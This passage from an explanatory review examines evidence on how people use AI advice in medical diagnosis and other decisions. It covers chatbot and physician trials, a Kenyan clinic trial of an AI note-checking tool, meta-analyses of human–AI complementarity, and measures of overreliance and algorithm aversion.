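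These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because an answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists scored better. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.3. But participants also chose among the suggestions little better than if they had picked at random. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed.

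Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

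The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a right answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The participants in such cases had supplied the relevant facts, so better descriptions might not have helped.

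When GPT-4o played the participant, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, so the simulations understated how often people fail to name one. The simulated participants also struggled with different scenarios than people did.

### What a better model would change

The three models Bean and colleagues tested are now old, as is the GPT-4 used in the physician trials. A better model would give fewer wrong answers and might choose the right course of action more often. But the older models already recognised a relevant condition in 95% of the full scenarios, so better medical knowledge alone could improve that result only slightly.

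A model could recover missing information by asking for it, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older outpatient study in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. It argues that tests that begin with a tidy case description leave out the gathering of this information, and proposes checking whether a model asks key questions before it answers.

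Other tests don't let the model ask clarifying questions. One such study, which also made the model choose one of four options, found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise this study and attribute many of the failures to its format, after testing five models from early 2026 with both exam-style questions and messages written as a patient might write them. Their tests involved no human users, so the results don't show whether people would give newer models better information or make better use of the replies.

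Newer models still depend on the information people give them. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 76% of cases from radiologists' written descriptions of the key findings, while GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 27% from the images themselves. Both the model and the input differed, so the gap doesn't show how much better GPT-5 is.

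A more accurate model does not make people better at spotting its remaining errors. If each error lowers the score on that case by 28 points, as estimated for the affected cases in Qazi and colleagues' trial, a model that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points, compared with 14 for a model that is wrong in half of them. If physicians came to trust the more accurate model so much that each error lowered the score by 40 points, the average would fall by 2 points. Overall performance would still be much better, but each patient who received a wrong recommendation would be in more danger. The follow-up trial, which used a newer model, can't show how large this effect is, because the researchers chose how often the model's advice was wrong.

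### From written cases to working clinics

Real practice has more checks than these trials. A doctor can examine the patient again, order a test, ask a colleague or change the treatment if it doesn't work, so a diagnosis that counts as a mistake in a trial might do no harm in a clinic. But written cases also leave out difficulties. Everett and colleagues note that their cases already included the history, examination and test results that a doctor normally has to seek out. The cases therefore don't show whether a model's early suggestion would stop a doctor from looking further.

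*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined an assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The study also found signs of overreliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which real patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for PreA's influence by comparing physicians' notes from consultations with and without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's content. But a physician who copied a correct diagnosis would have written much the same note as one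 who reached it alone, so the comparison would miss deference to good advice, and it would detect deference to bad advice only if that happened often.

The largest randomised evidence comes from 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers treat patients without a doctor present. The officers type notes into an electronic record, and a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the notes for possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), including OpenAI staff, first studied the tool in 39,849 visits. They designed it to appear only when needed, without the officer having to ask it a question, and to leave the decision to the officer.

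A later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. Officers with the tool documented visits and planned treatment better. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the tool was safe and improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

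Many patients in primary care recover whatever the treatment, so better decisions may not have changed outcomes. The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With about 9,600 patients in two equal groups, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. The tool could therefore have reduced treatment failures by about a fifth or increased them by almost two fifths. The true interval is probably wider because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

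The tool also can't check what an officer hasn't recorded. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said the tool prompted her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and that on any other day she would have sent the child home. The tool may have changed her decision, but only because she had listened to the child's chest.

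Qazi and colleagues planted dangerous errors in written cases, which researchers can't do in real patients' care. Researchers could instead run the tool for every patient, hide its alerts from randomly chosen officers, and have doctors judge afterwards which alerts were wrong. They could then measure how often the tool leads officers into a mistake by comparing treatment when a wrong alert was shown with treatment when one was hidden.

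## What pooled experiments show about AI-assisted decisions

Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as colleagues without it in one trial and clearly better in another. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments to estimate an average effect and find what it varies with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only papers that measured how well people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI performed a task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and they contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

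These experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average scores by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation). On this scale, called Hedges' g, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so on average there was no complementarity.

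### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Both averages can be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, a person alone is right in 70 and an AI alone is right in 85. With the AI's advice, the person corrects 11 of her mistakes but changes one right answer to a wrong one. Her score rises from 70 to 80, which is still 5 below the AI's.

If the law requires a doctor to decide, the useful comparison is between 80 and 70. A hospital that could let the AI decide alone also has to consider the AI's 85.

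The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, and they plan to keep updating the analysis. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

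The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments, so the change from 0.23 in 2024 is not good evidence that people are worse at using newer systems. The automated reading could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. When a second AI reviewed decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, it disagreed with 17% of them.

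In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people working alone. This can happen when journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the average gains of 0.64 and 0.53 may be too high.

### When the person was stronger

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.27 on decision tasks, where they chose among fixed options. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better by 0.19. This gain could be due to chance (95% interval −0.09 to 0.48, from 34 comparisons), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

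Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. This pattern may also explain part of the difference between tasks, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in *AutoAnalysis* that the AI's advantage over people was concentrated in decision tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which people and an AI detected fake hotel reviews and classified images of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%.

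That explanation is plausible, but the pattern could arise even if stronger people were no better at judging advice. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the person accepts 60% of the advice that would correct her and 20% of the advice that would mislead her. She scores 60 + 15 + 8 = 83, which is 2 below the AI. If she were instead right in 85 cases alone and the AI in 70, the same acceptance rates would give her 60 + 6 + 20 = 86, which beats both. It is harder to beat the better of the two when that is the AI, because a person who only sometimes follows a better adviser loses some of the benefit of its advice.

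### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person relies on an AI appropriately if they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement about how to measure it.

Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI. The rate of agreement does not show how many answers the advice changed, as in the example of the doctor who agreed with her software in 90 of 100 cases.

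Overreliance is usually measured as the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with, which also counts mistakes they would have made alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations. When the software generated a wrong suggestion but didn't display it, physicians' first diagnosis still matched in 40.4%. The difference of 16.5 percentage points was not statistically significant.

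Two newer measures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. One is how often the person changes a wrong answer when the AI is right, which is 11 of 25 times in the example where the person's score rises from 70 to 80. The other is how often the person keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong, which is 9 of 10 times in the same example. Both measures require asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did.

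Even these measures do not show whether the AI helps overall, because that also depends on how often it is wrong. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If people kept reacting the same way, this AI would lower accuracy overall only when it was wrong in more than about 74% of cases. The students among them gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so for them the limit would be about 58%.

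### Accepting too little and accepting the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare a person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. They object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, because following an AI that is right 90% of the time in a given kind of case is a good decision even when its advice turns out to be wrong.

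They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. If R is the rational decision-maker's expected score, B is the person's actual score, and Rᵐ is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level, then

R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B).

The first part, the reliance loss, comes from taking the AI's answer too often or too rarely. The second, the discrimination loss, comes from taking it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest improvement that combining the two sources could give over the better source alone.

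In the example, the person and the AI disagree in 35 cases. Suppose 20 of these are blurred images, and the AI gets 19 of them right. The other 15 are sharp images, and the person gets 9 of them right. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on the blurred images and the person on the sharp ones, and score 60 + 19 + 9 = 88. The table compares this score with two people who each score 80.

| | First person | Second person |
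|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 25) | 11 | 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 1 | 5 |
| Reliance level | 12 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Best possible score at that level | 80.8 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 7.2 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 8 |

The first person should accept more advice. The second already accepts the right amount but needs help to see which advice is good, so telling her to trust the AI more or less would not solve her problem.

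Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept.

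In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on it. No way of presenting the advice could have produced much complementarity. Some of the poor results in the meta-analyses may also be due to limited room for improvement, which can also occur when the AI's evidence largely overlaps with the person's.

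The measure depends on an accurate estimate of the rational score. If every case is unique, a benchmark fitted to the results can score higher than any real decision-maker could, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Grouping similar cases avoids this problem, and Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis that way.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives further evidence that being able to tell good advice from bad matters, apart from how accurate the AI is. It compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When that confidence was more informative, people using the AI were more likely to outperform both what they and what the AI achieved alone.

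### Why experiments find both automation bias and algorithm aversion

The second person in the table accepts half of the wrong advice and rejects 40% of the right advice. An experimenter who gave her only wrong advice would report overreliance, and one who gave her only right advice would report underreliance. The ten datasets described earlier, on diagnosis, deepfakes and other tasks, showed both errors together. Anyone who can't reliably tell right advice from wrong will make both errors unless they accept all advice or reject all of it.

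The choice of measure affects what pooled experiments show. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 pooled estimate by Lyell and Coiera that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. This is evidence of automation bias, but it does not measure how much right advice clinicians rejected.

Algorithm aversion is also a narrower concept than underreliance, since people often reject good advice from other people too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total, that compared how people respond to AI and to humans. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 among consumers.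 This aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and weaker in more realistic studies.

People who prefer a human adviser can still follow a machine's wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. The dermatologists worked on images from their own specialty, so the difference in results could be due to the participants or the task.

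Experts seem less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they may also reject more correct advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the medical research, reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. Perhaps experts accept less advice overall, whether it is right or wrong.

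In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists received suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When it was right, the two groups did about equally well (82.3% and 79.7%). The experienced radiologists were therefore better at resisting wrong suggestions and did no worse when the suggestions were right, though they may have ignored some right suggestions and reached the correct rating through their own skill.

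Training may also reduce one error without increasing the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same military target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point and to members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but say they can't prove it. Cadets who volunteer for a survey may also differ from the public in other ways.

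Motivation is another possible cause. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and so had little reason to check the advice. But the experts also knew more, so the difference may be due to knowledge, effort or both.

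An AI's past accuracy also affects how much people rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Seeing an AI make mistakes can instead lead to aversion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases where clinicians lost trust in an AI after seeing it make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

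### What the averages leave out

Most of the pooled experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 had conditions with feedback.

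Without feedback, people using AI performed 0.17 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, and with feedback they performed 0.12 better. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with people performing 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. But that gain comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies might explain the gain.

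The participants and systems were often unlike those in real workplaces. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI. All the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before mid-2023, so many of their systems are well behind current ones. *AutoAnalysis* is more recent but is still affected by the delay between an experiment and its publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

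Another problem is that researchers who plant errors choose how often the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to build their confidence, then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

The results also vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular use. In the 2024 analysis, 97.7% of the variation in how the combination compared with the better of the human or AI alone came from differences between the experiments or their conditions, not sampling error. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy if a doctor prevented a few of the most dangerous mistakes.
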